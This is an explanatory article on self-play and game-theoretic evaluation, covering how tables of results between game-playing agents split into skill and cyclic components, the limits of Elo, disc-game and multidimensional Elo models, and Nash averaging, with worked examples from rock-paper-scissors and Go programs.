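# Skill and cycles in symmetric zero-sum games: measuring them, rating agents and training populations by self-play

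## Self-play and the problem of cycles

Self-play trains a computer program to play a game by having it play against itself. Programs trained this way have matched or beaten the best human players at backgammon, chess and Go. The method suits games in which players have a consistent order of strength, so that a player who beats a strong opponent also beats everyone that opponent beats. In rock-paper-scissors, however, paper beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, so a program that keeps learning to beat its own latest version can cycle through the three moves forever. Most games that people play seriously involve both general skill and cycles, which makes it harder to rate a set of programs or train a better one.

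### Games, agents and tables of results

In a symmetric zero-sum game, two players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss. If f(A, B) is the score of agent A (a program that plays the game) against agent B, then f(B, A) = −f(A, B), and an agent scores zero on average against an exact copy of itself. The simplest scoring counts a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. When results between two agents vary from game to game, *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) offers the option of subtracting one half from the probability of winning, so an agent with a 70% chance scores 0.2 and its opponent −0.2.

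Chess is not symmetric, because White moves first. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, make turn-based games symmetric by counting two games as one, with each agent moving first in one of them. A strategy in the combined game specifies how to play both White and Black, and if A beats B as White but loses as Black, the two tie. Pollack and Blair, in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, used the same method for backgammon and also repeated the dice rolls in the second game, so that two identical players would always win one game each. A single program can play both sides of chess if the input is rearranged so that it always receives its own pieces in one place and the opponent's in another, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

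In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that fixes a move for every position that could arise. Chess has too many such plans to list, so researchers treat each trained agent as one strategy and study the much smaller game in which each player only chooses which agent to use. Czarnecki and colleagues call this an empirical game. Two copies of a neural network saved at different points in training count as two strategies, since they may play differently.

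The results between every pair of agents form a payoff matrix. In the matrix for rock-paper-scissors, each entry is the score of the row against the column:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Every entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal, as in any symmetric zero-sum game.

### Best responses and equilibrium

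The best response to an opponent is the strategy that scores highest against it. Paper is the best response to rock, for example. An opponent may also use a mixed strategy, which picks among the options at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose it plays rock and paper half the time each, and a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Paper then averages 0.5, because it wins half its games and draws the rest. Scissors wins half and loses half, for an average of 0, and rock averages −0.5, so paper is again the best response.

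In a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is a mixture of agents that no agent beats on average. In rock-paper-scissors this mixture plays each option a third of the time, so on average it wins, loses and draws equally often whatever the opponent plays. Any other mixture loses on average to some option, as the half-and-half mixture above loses to paper. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium, though some games have more than one.

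Balduzzi and colleagues loosely describe the equilibrium as the replacement for a best agent in games that have none. It is a cautious choice that can miss easy wins. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mixture scores zero on average against an opponent that always plays rock, while paper would win every game.

### A ladder and a cycle

Now take three players with ratings of 0, 1 and 2, and let each score the difference between its own rating and its opponent's.

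| | Novice (0) | Club player (1) | Expert (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| **Club player** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Expert** | +2 | +1 | 0 |

The expert is the best response to every opponent, so the equilibrium is to always play the expert. Three ratings reproduce the whole table. No ratings could do this for rock-paper-scissors, because paper would have to be rated above rock, rock above scissors, and scissors above paper.

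A game is additive if its payoffs are exactly differences of ratings. It is monotonic, in the sense that Czarnecki and colleagues use, if A beating B and B beating C always means that A beats C. A cycle breaks this rule with a chain of wins that leads back to the player it started from. A game can be monotonic without being additive. If the scoring records only wins and losses, the expert beats the novice by 1, the same margin by which the expert beats the club player and the club player beats the novice. The order is consistent, but rating differences would require the expert to beat the novice by 2. Balduzzi and colleagues use "transitive" to mean additive, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, use it to mean monotonic.

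Pure ladders and pure cycles are mostly teaching examples. In real games, a learning algorithm has to gain skill and cope with cycles at the same time. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) models these two demands with a pure ladder and a pure cycle, each with any number of strategies. Even rock-paper-scissors involves some skill when players repeat it. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) describes a ten-round version, in which agents remember the last three rounds, as highly but not fully cyclic. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted three-way cycles in chess data from the online servers Lichess and FICS, although chess looks like a plain contest of skill.

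A table can also miss a cycle if it leaves out some of the cycle's members. Without scissors, the first table would show only that paper beats rock. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that looks inferior within a population could always belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet.

### What self-play assumes

In its simplest form, self-play trains each new version of an agent against the version just before it. Some authors, including Zhang and colleagues, also use the term for training against older versions. The training is usually reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent to make choices that lead to wins more often. Self-play is convenient because the opponent improves along with the learner. An agent has almost nothing left to learn from a weak opponent it always beats, but a copy of itself is always a close match. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*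 (2025) calls the result a natural curriculum.

Self-play assumes, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, that if each version of an agent beats the one before it, it also beats all the earlier ones. This is true in transitive games, where if agent A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C.

This is false in rock-paper-scissors, as we can see by working through a few generations by hand. The first agent always plays rock, and each later one is the best response to the one before it.

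| Generation | Plays | Score against the previous generation | Score against the one before that | Average against rock, paper and scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | | | 0 |
| 2 | Paper | +1 | | 0 |
| 3 | Scissors | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | Rock | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | Paper | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Generation 4 plays the same strategy as generation 1. The third column shows an unbroken run of victories, and ratings that rose with each win over the previous generation would climb without limit. Yet generation 301, which comes after 300 such victories, still plays rock every time. From the third generation on, each one loses to the version two steps back. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an announcement of the company's StarCraft program, reports the same cycle and describes the agent as "chasing its tail". Losing the ability to beat earlier versions is usually called forgetting.

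Real learners change gradually, but they can still cycle. Take an agent that plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Against a copy of it, paper scores 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 on average, rock scores 0 and scissors −0.1, so training moves the agent towards paper. Once paper is the most common choice, scissors has a positive average score. With simple small-step learning rules, the agent circles around the even mixture of one third each without settling on it. An agent that started at exactly this mixture would stay there, but training doesn't lead other agents to it.

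### How the question arose

Arpad Elo's rating system, now standard in chess and Go, gives each player one number and predicts results from the differences, which assumes that players can be ranked by strength. In 1951 George W. Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past choices and not just to the latest one. Self-play entered artificial intelligence with Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, but for decades, Pollack and Blair recall, self-taught players tended to develop odd, brittle habits that failed against outsiders. Self-play had more success in backgammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that chose the moves for both sides, began with random play and, with some hand-designed inputs added, came within one point of the former world champion Bill Robertie over 40 games.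 DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. The company's next target was StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies while seeing only part of the map, and in this game cycles were too important to ignore. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the game's "vast space of cyclic, non-transitive strategies and counter-strategies".

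Direct checks of the assumption gave different results in backgammon and StarCraft II. Pollack and Blair trained a backgammon network by a very crude form of self-play. They changed its weights at random and, whenever the changed version won, shifted the network slightly towards it. They then played networks from the whole run against saved copies from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Losses against each saved copy fell as training went on, dropping below 50% at about the generation the copy came from. This fits a steady rise in skill without cycles, at least along that one line of descent. In their first attempt, the network had at times got worse against an outside program, which they attributed to judging each challenger on too few games. So an agent can get worse because a weaker challenger wins by luck, without any cycle.

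Vinyals and colleagues compared training methods for StarCraft II in a simplified setting and recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over time. It was 46% under plain self-play and about 70% under methods that kept past versions among the opponents. Yet the plain self-play agent had a higher Elo rating than agents that trained only against past versions. This shows that an agent can have a good rating even when self-play's assumption fails, though it doesn't prove that there was a cycle, since a network can also lose a skill that it has stopped practising. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, played 20% of its training games against past versions, because an agent that only has to beat its immediate predecessor may need only a narrow set of strategies.

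Hidden information and simultaneous moves can contribute to cycles, but cycles also occur in chess, which has neither. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, where both players see everything, and that it can oscillate in games such as poker. Chess has a strategy that never loses a two-game match, whereas in rock-paper-scissors every fixed choice loses to another. But the existence of a perfect player doesn't put the imperfect players in order, and every agent in training is imperfect, so the three-way cycles in the chess data are compatible with the convergence result.

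Self-play can also stall without cycling. Pollack and Blair describe a "mediocre stable state", in which a learner repeats the same kinds of game, or draws with itself indefinitely, and never reaches the positions where an outside opponent could exploit its weaknesses. They thought backgammon escaped this because it has no draws and because the dice can reverse who is winning until late in the game. A stalled learner needs to meet new situations, whereas a cycling learner may have already met every relevant opponent and needs to stay good against all of them at once.

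Researchers still run into these difficulties. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that self-play is known to make agents overfit to a single opponent and forget past ones, and discusses training against a pool of earlier versions of the agents as the remedy.

A population of agents and a table of their results therefore raise several questions. How much of the table do ratings explain, and how much is cyclic? What rating should an agent get when there is no consistent order? Do the cycles occur among weak players, strong ones or both? Which opponents should the next agent train against, and does it help to include some agents trained only to find weaknesses in others? If the agents are copies of one another, what does each have reason to learn about the rest? How can we tell whether the winner would also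 beat an opponent from outside the population? Does any of this apply to language models, which developers now also train by self-play?

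## Splitting a table of results into skill and cycles

Every table of results from a symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a skill table and a cyclic table. The skill table contains differences between agents' ratings, and in the cyclic table each agent's gains and losses cancel out. The two tables can be calculated in a spreadsheet, but they are harder to interpret, because the cyclic share of the results depends on the scale used for win rates and on which agents are included.

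### Three Go programs

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examines three Go programs whose results form a cycle. Two are versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. One uses a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other uses a policy network, which proposes moves. The third is Zen, a rival program. The value version won 70% of its games against the policy version, the policy version won 100% against Zen, and Zen won 60% against the value version.

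The procedure for splitting such a table has five steps:

1. Estimate the win rate P(i, j) of every agent i against every agent j from the games between them.
2. Turn the win rates into an antisymmetric table A, in which A(j, i) = −A(i, j). The simplest way is to subtract one half from each win rate.
3. Take the mean of each row, including the zero for the agent against itself. This is the agent's rating.
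4. For each pair, subtract the second agent's rating from the first agent's. These differences make up the transitive component.
5. Subtract the transitive component from A. The remainder is the cyclic component.

For the Go programs, steps 1 to 3 give this table:

| | Value | Policy | Zen | Rating (row mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value** | 0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.033 |
| **Policy** | −0.2 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.100 |
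| **Zen** | +0.1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.133 |

Steps 4 and 5 then split the result of each pairing:

| Pairing | Result | Rating difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value against policy | 0.2 | −0.067 | 0.267 |
| Policy against Zen | 0.5 | 0.233 | 0.267 |
| Zen against value | 0.1 | −0.167 | 0.267 |

The remainder is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which every win has a margin of 0.267. The squares of the three results sum to 0.30, and the squares of the three remainders sum to 0.213. By this measure, 71% of the table is cyclic and ratings explain the other 29%.

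The ratings put the policy version first, although it lost 70% of its games to the value version, and Zen last, although it beat the value version. Any ranking of three agents in a cycle contradicts at least one result, and the order value, policy, Zen would contradict only one. The ratings contradict two because the policy version's lopsided win over Zen outweighs both of the closer results. Ratings can also differ sharply from an equilibrium. The equilibrium mixture for this table gives the top-rated policy version the least weight of the three.

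### Why every table splits this way

The theorem behind the procedure comes from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), by Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues, who wanted to rank alternatives from voters' scores. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues applied it to results between agents. In symbols,

A(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + C(i, j),

where r(i) is the mean of row i and every row of C sums to zero. It is easy to check. The ratings average zero, because every entry of A cancels against its mirror image. Row i of the table of rating differences therefore has the mean r(i), the same as row i of A, and subtracting one from the other leaves a row with a mean of zero.

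The two parts are orthogonal, meaning that their entry-by-entry products add up to zero. This is because each r(i) in that sum multiplies the total of row i of C, each r(j) multiplies the total of column j, and all of these totals are zero. The squared sizes of the two parts therefore add up to the squared size of A, so it makes sense to call a table 71% cyclic. Orthogonality also makes the row means the least-squares ratings, so no other ratings leave a smaller remainder. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* connects these ratings to the Borda count, an old voting method that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter places below it.

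Ratings can explain a table completely only if the results around every loop of three agents sum to zero. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues call this sum, A(i, j) + A(j, k) + A(k, i), the curl. If the results are rating differences, each rating appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the curl is zero. Conversely, if every three agents have zero curl, the table is additive. The Go programs have a curl of 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8, and a third of that is the remainder of 0.267. In a table of n agents, the cyclic component for a pair is the sum of its curls with each possible third agent, divided by n.

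Row means give the right ratings only if every pair has played. If some pairs haven't, the analyst has to find the ratings by least squares, and the remainder has two parts. One comes from loops of three agents, and the other, the harmonic component, comes from longer loops that can't be divided into loops of three because games are missing. Suppose four agents each beat the next one round a ring, and opposite agents have never met. The results form a cycle, but the curl test can't detect it because no three of the agents have all played one another.

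Similar decompositions exist for games that are neither symmetric nor zero-sum. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Parrilo and colleagues, 2010) divides any finite game into a potential, a harmonic and a nonstrategic part. In a potential game, one shared function tracks what each player gains by changing its own choice, and there is always an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Harmonic games almost never have such an equilibrium. The nonstrategic part consists of payoffs that a player's own choice can't affect. In a symmetric zero-sum game, rating differences make a potential game, since switching to an agent with a rating two points higher gains two points whatever the opponent does, and the cyclic component makes a harmonic game. A game close to a potential game has approximate equilibria close to the potential game's equilibria. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game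 Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses this split to define a measure that is zero exactly when a game is harmonic. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (Cheung and Tao, 2020) instead uses the fact that every two-player game is the sum of a zero-sum game and a game in which both players receive the same payoff. *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (Vadori, Savani and colleagues, 2022) combines three such distinctions, including transitive against cyclic, to divide any two-player game into eight components.

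### The cyclic share depends on the scale

The other common way to make win rates antisymmetric, besides subtracting one half, is to take the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. The log-odds are 0 for a 50% chance, 0.85 for 70% and 4.6 for 99%. They are infinite for a 100% win rate, so an analyst has to clip that win rate, which means replacing it with a slightly lower one.

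If the policy version's 100% against Zen is clipped to 99%, the Go table is 52% cyclic on the log-odds scale, down from 71%. Clipping to 99.9% gives 46%. As the clipped value approaches 100%, that result outweighs the other two and the cyclic share falls towards one third. The programs and their games are the same in every case. A perfect record over 20 games looks the same in a table of win rates as one over 2,000, though the two justify very different clips.

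The scale can also create a cyclic component where there is no cycle. Suppose three agents have log-odds ratings of 0, 2 and 4. The strongest beats the middle agent 88% of the time, the middle agent beats the weakest 88% of the time, and the strongest beats the weakest 98% of the time. Ratings explain these results fully on the log-odds scale. Subtracting one half from each win rate gives 0.38, 0.38 and 0.48. In an additive table, the last figure would be the sum of the first two, 0.76, but no score on this scale can exceed 0.5. The curl is 0.28, and the procedure gives a cyclic component of 5%.

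If one half is subtracted from each win rate, an agent's row mean is how far its average win rate is above or below 50%. Log-odds suit agents that keep getting stronger after they win nearly every game, but they give most weight to lopsided results, which are the hardest to estimate from a few games. Both scales give a positive number exactly when the win rate is above 50%, so if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A on one scale, they also do on the other. Because the choice of scale doesn't affect which loops of wins exist, it is worth counting them as well as computing a share.

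### Elo's formula and where it fails

Elo's model is additive on the log-odds scale. If players i and j have ratings r(i) and r(j), the predicted probability that i wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(r(i) − r(j))/400)).

A player with a lead of 200 Elo points has a 76% chance of winning, and a player with a lead of 400 has a 91% chance. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant, usually 16 or 32, times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted chance of winning. With a constant of 16, a player who is 200 points ahead gains about 4 points by winning and loses about 12 by losing. One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points, so the three agents with log-odds ratings of 0, 2 and 4 would each be about 347 points from the next.

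Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues show that if all pairs play equally often, Elo ratings settle where each agent's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. Many different tables have the same totals, and Elo gives them all the same ratings. For example, rock, paper and scissors get equal ratings, so Elo predicts a 50% chance in every pairing. Elo reproduces a table exactly only if the curl of the log-odds is zero for every three agents.

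Elo can fail even when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games in which the first player beats both of the others narrowly and the second beats the third easily. Suppose the first wins 60% of its games against each of the others and the second wins 90% against the third. The first player is the strongest, but its win rates add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the second player's add up to 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so Elo gives the second player the higher rating and predicts that it will beat the first.

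No change of scale can fix this, because in any model based on rating differences, the first player's lead over the third is its lead over the second plus the second's lead over the third. The first player should then beat the third at least 90% of the time, but it wins only 60%. A game can therefore be monotonic without being additive in two ways. The agents with log-odds ratings of 0, 2 and 4 become additive on the right scale, and Balduzzi and colleagues use "monotonic" in their 2019 paper only for games like that. The players with win rates of 60%, 60% and 90% have a consistent order, but rating differences can't reproduce their win rates on any scale.

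Here are the cyclic shares for the examples so far, with win rates of 100% clipped to 99% for the log-odds:

| Agents | Loop of wins? | Cyclic share, one half subtracted | Cyclic share, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper and scissors | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Three Go programs | Yes | 71% | 52% |
| Log-odds ratings 0, 2 and 4 | No | 5% | 0% |
| Win rates 60%, 60% and 90% | No | 30% | 31% |

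With three agents and no ties, a share above two thirds can come only from a cycle, and a share below one third only from a consistent order. A share in between could come from either. The 71% for the Go programs is therefore enough to show that they form a cycle, but the 52% is not.

### The disc game and the Schur decomposition

Balduzzi and colleagues use a simple model of cycles called the disc game, in which each agent is a point in a disc. The score of agent (a, b) against agent (c, d) is ad − bc. This is the area of the parallelogram that the two points span with the centre, counted as positive if the turn from the first point to the second is anticlockwise and negative if it is clockwise. Agents further from the centre therefore win and lose by more. An agent beats every opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to every opponent less than half a turn clockwise,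 so no agent beats all the others.

Three agents on the rim at 0, 120 and 240 degrees form rock-paper-scissors, and each beats the next by 0.87 if the disc has a radius of 1. If they are at 0, 60 and 120 degrees instead, the first beats the second and third, and the second beats the third, again all by 0.87, so they have a consistent order. Bertrand and colleagues proved that, in general, the agents include a cycle if the centre of the disc is inside the smallest convex shape that contains all their points, and have a consistent order if the centre is outside it.

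The Schur decomposition splits any antisymmetric table into a sum of disc games, each with its own plane. It gives each agent a point in every plane, and the agent's result against an opponent is the sum of the signed areas from all the planes. The largest disc game comes first, so an analyst can approximate the table by keeping only the first one or two planes. Balduzzi and colleagues compare this method to principal component analysis, the standard way of reducing ordinary data to a few dimensions.

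Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues plotted two tables of four agents in this way, and each needed only one plane. The points for the additive table lay on a straight line, and the points for the cyclic table, in which each agent beat the next, lay on a circle around the centre. Every additive table gives a straight line, but some cyclic tables need more than one plane. For example, a table of ten agents needs four planes if each agent beats the next in a cycle and all other pairs tie.

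The Schur decomposition doesn't always separate skill from cycles, because its first plane can contain some of each. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues therefore recommend subtracting the rating differences first and decomposing only the remainder. The ratings are then still easy to interpret as average performance.

### Multidimensional Elo

An obvious way to extend Elo would be to give each player several ratings, say for attack and defence, and predict results from a weighted sum of them. This achieves nothing, because the weighted sum is itself one number and the model is still ordinary Elo. Multidimensional Elo, or mElo, instead gives each player i a rating r(i) and a point (x(i), y(i)) in a disc game. Its predicted log-odds are

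r(i) − r(j) + x(i)y(j) − y(i)x(j).

More planes can be added if one is not enough. As in ordinary Elo, the ratings and points can be updated after every game in proportion to the prediction error. The version that Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues published uses a higher learning rate for the ratings than for the points.

They fitted Elo and the one-plane version of mElo to results among eight Go programs, seven variants of AlphaGo and Zen. The total error in the predicted win rates, measured as the square root of the summed squares, was 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for mElo. These are the predictions for the three programs in the cycle:

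| | Actual | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value beats policy | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Value beats Zen | 40% | 58% | 46% |
| Policy beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, and mElo picks the right one in all three. But this is a weak test. Eight programs have only 28 pairings, and mElo has 24 adjustable numbers (not all independent) to Elo's 8, so we would expect it to fit more closely. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues don't mention holding back any results to check the predictions. Their example shows that mElo can represent a cycle that Elo can't, but not whether it would predict new pairings better.

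### Are real games transitive but not additive?

Bertrand and colleagues argue that most real games have a consistent order of strength, and that Elo's error is its assumption of additivity. They call games with a consistent order transitive rather than monotonic, the term used here. They object to removing Elo-style ratings first, as mElo does, because any non-additive part of the results then ends up in the cyclic component, even if it comes from a consistent order. For example, the standard procedure counts the results of the players with win rates of 60%, 60% and 90% as about 30% cyclic.

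Their alternative is to apply the Schur decomposition directly to the log-odds, without subtracting ratings. At most one of the resulting disc games can have a consistent order, and all the others are cyclic. If the consistent one exists, a rotation of its plane makes every agent's second coordinate positive. The predicted log-odds then take the form

v(i) v(j) (s(i) − s(j)),

where s is an agent's strength and v its consistency. The stronger agent is always the favourite, and consistency determines by how much. An agent with high consistency reliably beats weaker opponents and reliably loses to stronger ones. If all consistencies are 1, this is Elo's model again.

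This model fits the 60%, 60% and 90% example exactly. One solution has strengths of 2.2, 1.1 and 0 and consistencies of 0.18, 2 and 1. The first player is the strongest but so inconsistent that it beats the others only narrowly. For the three Go programs, the same method gives a single disc game with the centre inside the triangle, so their results count as entirely cyclic. Any table of three agents fits exactly into one plane, so neither example is strong evidence for the model, and Bertrand and colleagues needed larger tables to test it.

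They first tested the method on artificial games that mixed an Elo game with a cyclic disc game. They hid 20% of the entries, fitted each model to the rest and measured the mean squared error on the hidden ones. In the pure disc game, Elo had an error of 0.079 and a one-plane disc model had an error close to zero. In an even mixture of the two games, the one-plane model's error was 0.034, only slightly below Elo's 0.036, but adding a second plane reduced it to 0.0025. This fits the theory, because a game with both skill and a cycle generally needs a plane for each.

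They then used tables of results between computer players that Czarnecki and colleagues had collected. For Go and for AlphaStar's agents, the centre lay outside the shape formed by the agents' points, as it should if skill dominates. Averaged over all the games, the disc model predicted hidden results better than both Elo and mElo, with fewer parameters than mElo. The gains over Elo were largest in games that researchers consider cyclic, such as Kuhn poker, a tiny version of the game, and Blotto, in which players divide a budget among several battlefields. In Connect Four and a small version of the board game Quoridor, extra planes didn't improve the predictions, and Bertrand and colleagues say they can't explain why.

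The comparison with mElo is hard to interpret because Bertrand and colleagues fitted their version of mElo to win rates minus one half, whereas the original uses log-odds. mElo contains Elo as a special case, with every agent's point at the centre of the disc, so it should fit a pure Elo game almost perfectly. On the artificial Elo game, however, their version had an error of 0.0027, while Elo's was practically zero. Some of the disc model's advantage over mElo must therefore come from the difference in scale and not from the disc model's different treatment of skill.

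Bertrand and colleagues studied human players using 4.7 million chess games between strong players on Lichess and 1.7 million games from StarCraft II tournaments. Many pairs of players had met only a few times, so the researchers varied the minimum number of games a pair needed to be included. For chess, the main disc game became fully consistent once they kept only pairs with more than 80 games. For StarCraft II, it was less consistent than for chess even with a threshold of 200 games. The disc model predicted StarCraft II results somewhat better than Elo, but only after they added a penalty that pulled every consistency towards 1 to prevent overfitting.

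Their claim that real games are transitive is weaker than it sounds, because they call a game transitive if its largest disc game is, in which case the smaller ones are all cyclic. The claim is therefore compatible with the three-way cycles that other researchers have counted among Lichess players, and with the cycles that AlphaStar's developers met in training. Some cycles may also be missing from the StarCraft data, because they pooled each player's games regardless of which race (faction) the player chose, and a player's weakness against one race can cancel out in the average. They have stronger evidence for the other half of their claim, that real games are not additive, because Elo did worse on held-out results across many games. So when the standard procedure finds a sizeable cyclic component in a population of agents, this may only show that some agents win less consistently than others.

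### How the choice of agents changes the split

A rating in this procedure is an average over the agents in the table, so it changes when the table does. Balduzzi and colleagues' version of the theorem makes this explicit by starting from a probability distribution over the possible agents, of which there may be infinitely many. An agent's rating is its expected score against an opponent drawn from that distribution, and a game is cyclic if every agent's rating is zero. The disc game is cyclic if opponents are drawn evenly from the whole disc, but the same rules produce a consistent order if opponents come from only one half of it. Any measure of how cyclic StarCraft is must therefore specify which StarCraft players it covers.

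Adding weak agents to a population can greatly reduce its cyclic share. Rock, paper and scissors alone are 100% cyclic. If we add one agent that always loses to all three, half of the squared size is transitive. With nine such agents, which tie with one another, the cyclic share falls to 10%, even though the three original agents are still the strongest and still form a cycle. A population that includes many early training versions can therefore look mostly transitive even if its best members form a cycle.

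Luck has the opposite effect. Suppose n agents are equally good, every pair plays the same number of games, and the recorded win rates differ from 50% only by chance. The table has n(n − 1)/2 independent entries, and ratings can account for only n − 1 dimensions, so on average a fraction (n − 2)/n of the squared size will be cyclic. That is 80% for ten agents and 98% for a hundred. This may partly explain why chess looked fully consistent to Bertrand and colleagues only when they restricted the data to pairs with many games. An analyst can guard against this effect by dividing the games into two halves and separating skill from cycles in each, since a real cycle will turn up in both.

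Duplicate agents also distort the result. In an example from Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, and all three have the same rating. With one half subtracted from the win rates, adding a second copy of C lowers A's rating to −0.1, because A now faces its worst opponent twice, and raises B's to 0.1, because B now faces two copies of the agent it usually beats. The cyclic share drops from 100% to 90%, and B is rated above A despite still losing to it 90% of the time. Saved versions from a training run are often near-copies of one another, so the ratings depend partly on how often the developers saved.

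## Rating agents when results form cycles

An agent's average score, like its Elo rating, depends on how often each opponent appears in the pool. Nash averaging, which Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed alongside multidimensional Elo, instead rates each agent by its expected score against an equilibrium mixture of the pool. Copies of an agent share the weight that a single copy would have in the mixture. However, the strongest agents often tie, and a small change in the results can change some ratings a lot.

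### How copies distort averages and Elo

Adding copies of a program to the pool can change the rankings, even though no program gets better or worse at Go. With one copy of each of the three Go programs, AlphaGo's policy version leads the value version by 0.067 in average score. The lead grows to 0.2 with two copies of Zen and to 0.47 with ten. Adding copies of the policy version reduces its lead. The two versions are level when the pool has two copies of it, and the value version is ahead when there are three.

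Elo has the same weakness even when agents have a consistent order. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. Elo ratings for these three agents predict that A will beat C in 78% of games. With ten copies of B in the pool, the prediction falls to 63%, because close games against B now make up most of A's and C's results.

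People can also exploit this. LMArena is a website where users vote between the answers of two language models. It rates them with the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same formula as Elo but fits all the results at once and assumes that strengths don't change. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes two attacks on such sites, submitting extra models and submitting chosen prompts, and reports large gains in rank for many models.

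Removing the duplicates by hand is difficult because two networks with different weights may play almost identically, and somebody would have to decide how similar two agents must be to count as duplicates.

### Nash averaging step by step

The method has five steps:

1. Start from the same antisymmetric table of results, A, as in the split into skill and cycles.
2. Treat A as the payoffs of a new game, in which each of two players chooses an agent or a mixture of agents.
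3. Find the Nash equilibria of this game. These are the mixtures p for which A(i, 1)p(1) + … + A(i, n)p(n) is at most zero for every agent i, so that no agent beats the mixture on average.
4. If there are several, take the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p(i) log p(i), which is the most evenly spread.
5. Rate each agent by its expected score against this mixture, which is the sum in step 3.

When three agents form a cycle, each agent's weight in the equilibrium is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The policy version beats Zen by 0.5, Zen beats the value version by 0.1 and the value version beats the policy version by 0.2. Dividing by the total of 0.8 gives weights of 0.625 for the value version, 0.125 for the policy version and 0.25 for Zen. The policy version scores −0.2 × 0.625 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0 against this mixture, and the other two also score zero.

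| | Average score, one Zen | Average score, two Zens | Nash weight, one Zen | Nash weight, two Zens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value** | 0.033 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| **Policy** | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| **Each Zen** | −0.133 | −0.100 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The policy version has the least weight because it beats Zen so heavily that a small share of it keeps Zen from gaining an advantage, and a larger share would give the value version an advantage.

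An agent's Nash rating is its average score against the equilibrium mixture, not its weight in that mixture. All three programs have a rating of zero, which is the highest possible, since no agent can score above zero against an equilibrium. Any agent with a positive weight must score exactly zero, because the mixture scores zero against itself and this score is the weighted average of its members' scores. If none of them is above zero, none can be below it. Agents with zero weight usually have negative ratings.

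These weights are calculated from win rates minus one half. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues use log-odds for this method instead. On that scale, the weights become 0.79, 0.07 and 0.14 if the policy version's perfect record is clipped to 99%, and the ratings are still all zero.

Step 4 matters when agents tie. Suppose A and B each beat the other half the time, A always beats C, and B beats C 60% of the time. Any mixture of A and B is an equilibrium, so C's rating could be anything from −0.5 (against A alone) to −0.1 (against B alone). The most even mixture, half A and half B, gives C a rating of −0.3. There is always exactly one most even equilibrium, because blending two different equilibria that were equally even would produce another equilibrium more even than either.

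### Three properties

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues wanted a rating method that is interpretable, invariant to copies and continuous.

Interpretability means that the method gives sensible answers in simple cases. If a table is purely cyclic, the equilibrium is an even mixture of all the agents and every rating is zero. If the table is additive, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the top agent, or splits it evenly between agents tied for the top, and each agent's rating is minus its distance from the top. The expert, club player and novice from the earlier ladder would have ratings of 0, −1 and −2. There is no simple formula for tables with both skill and cycles.

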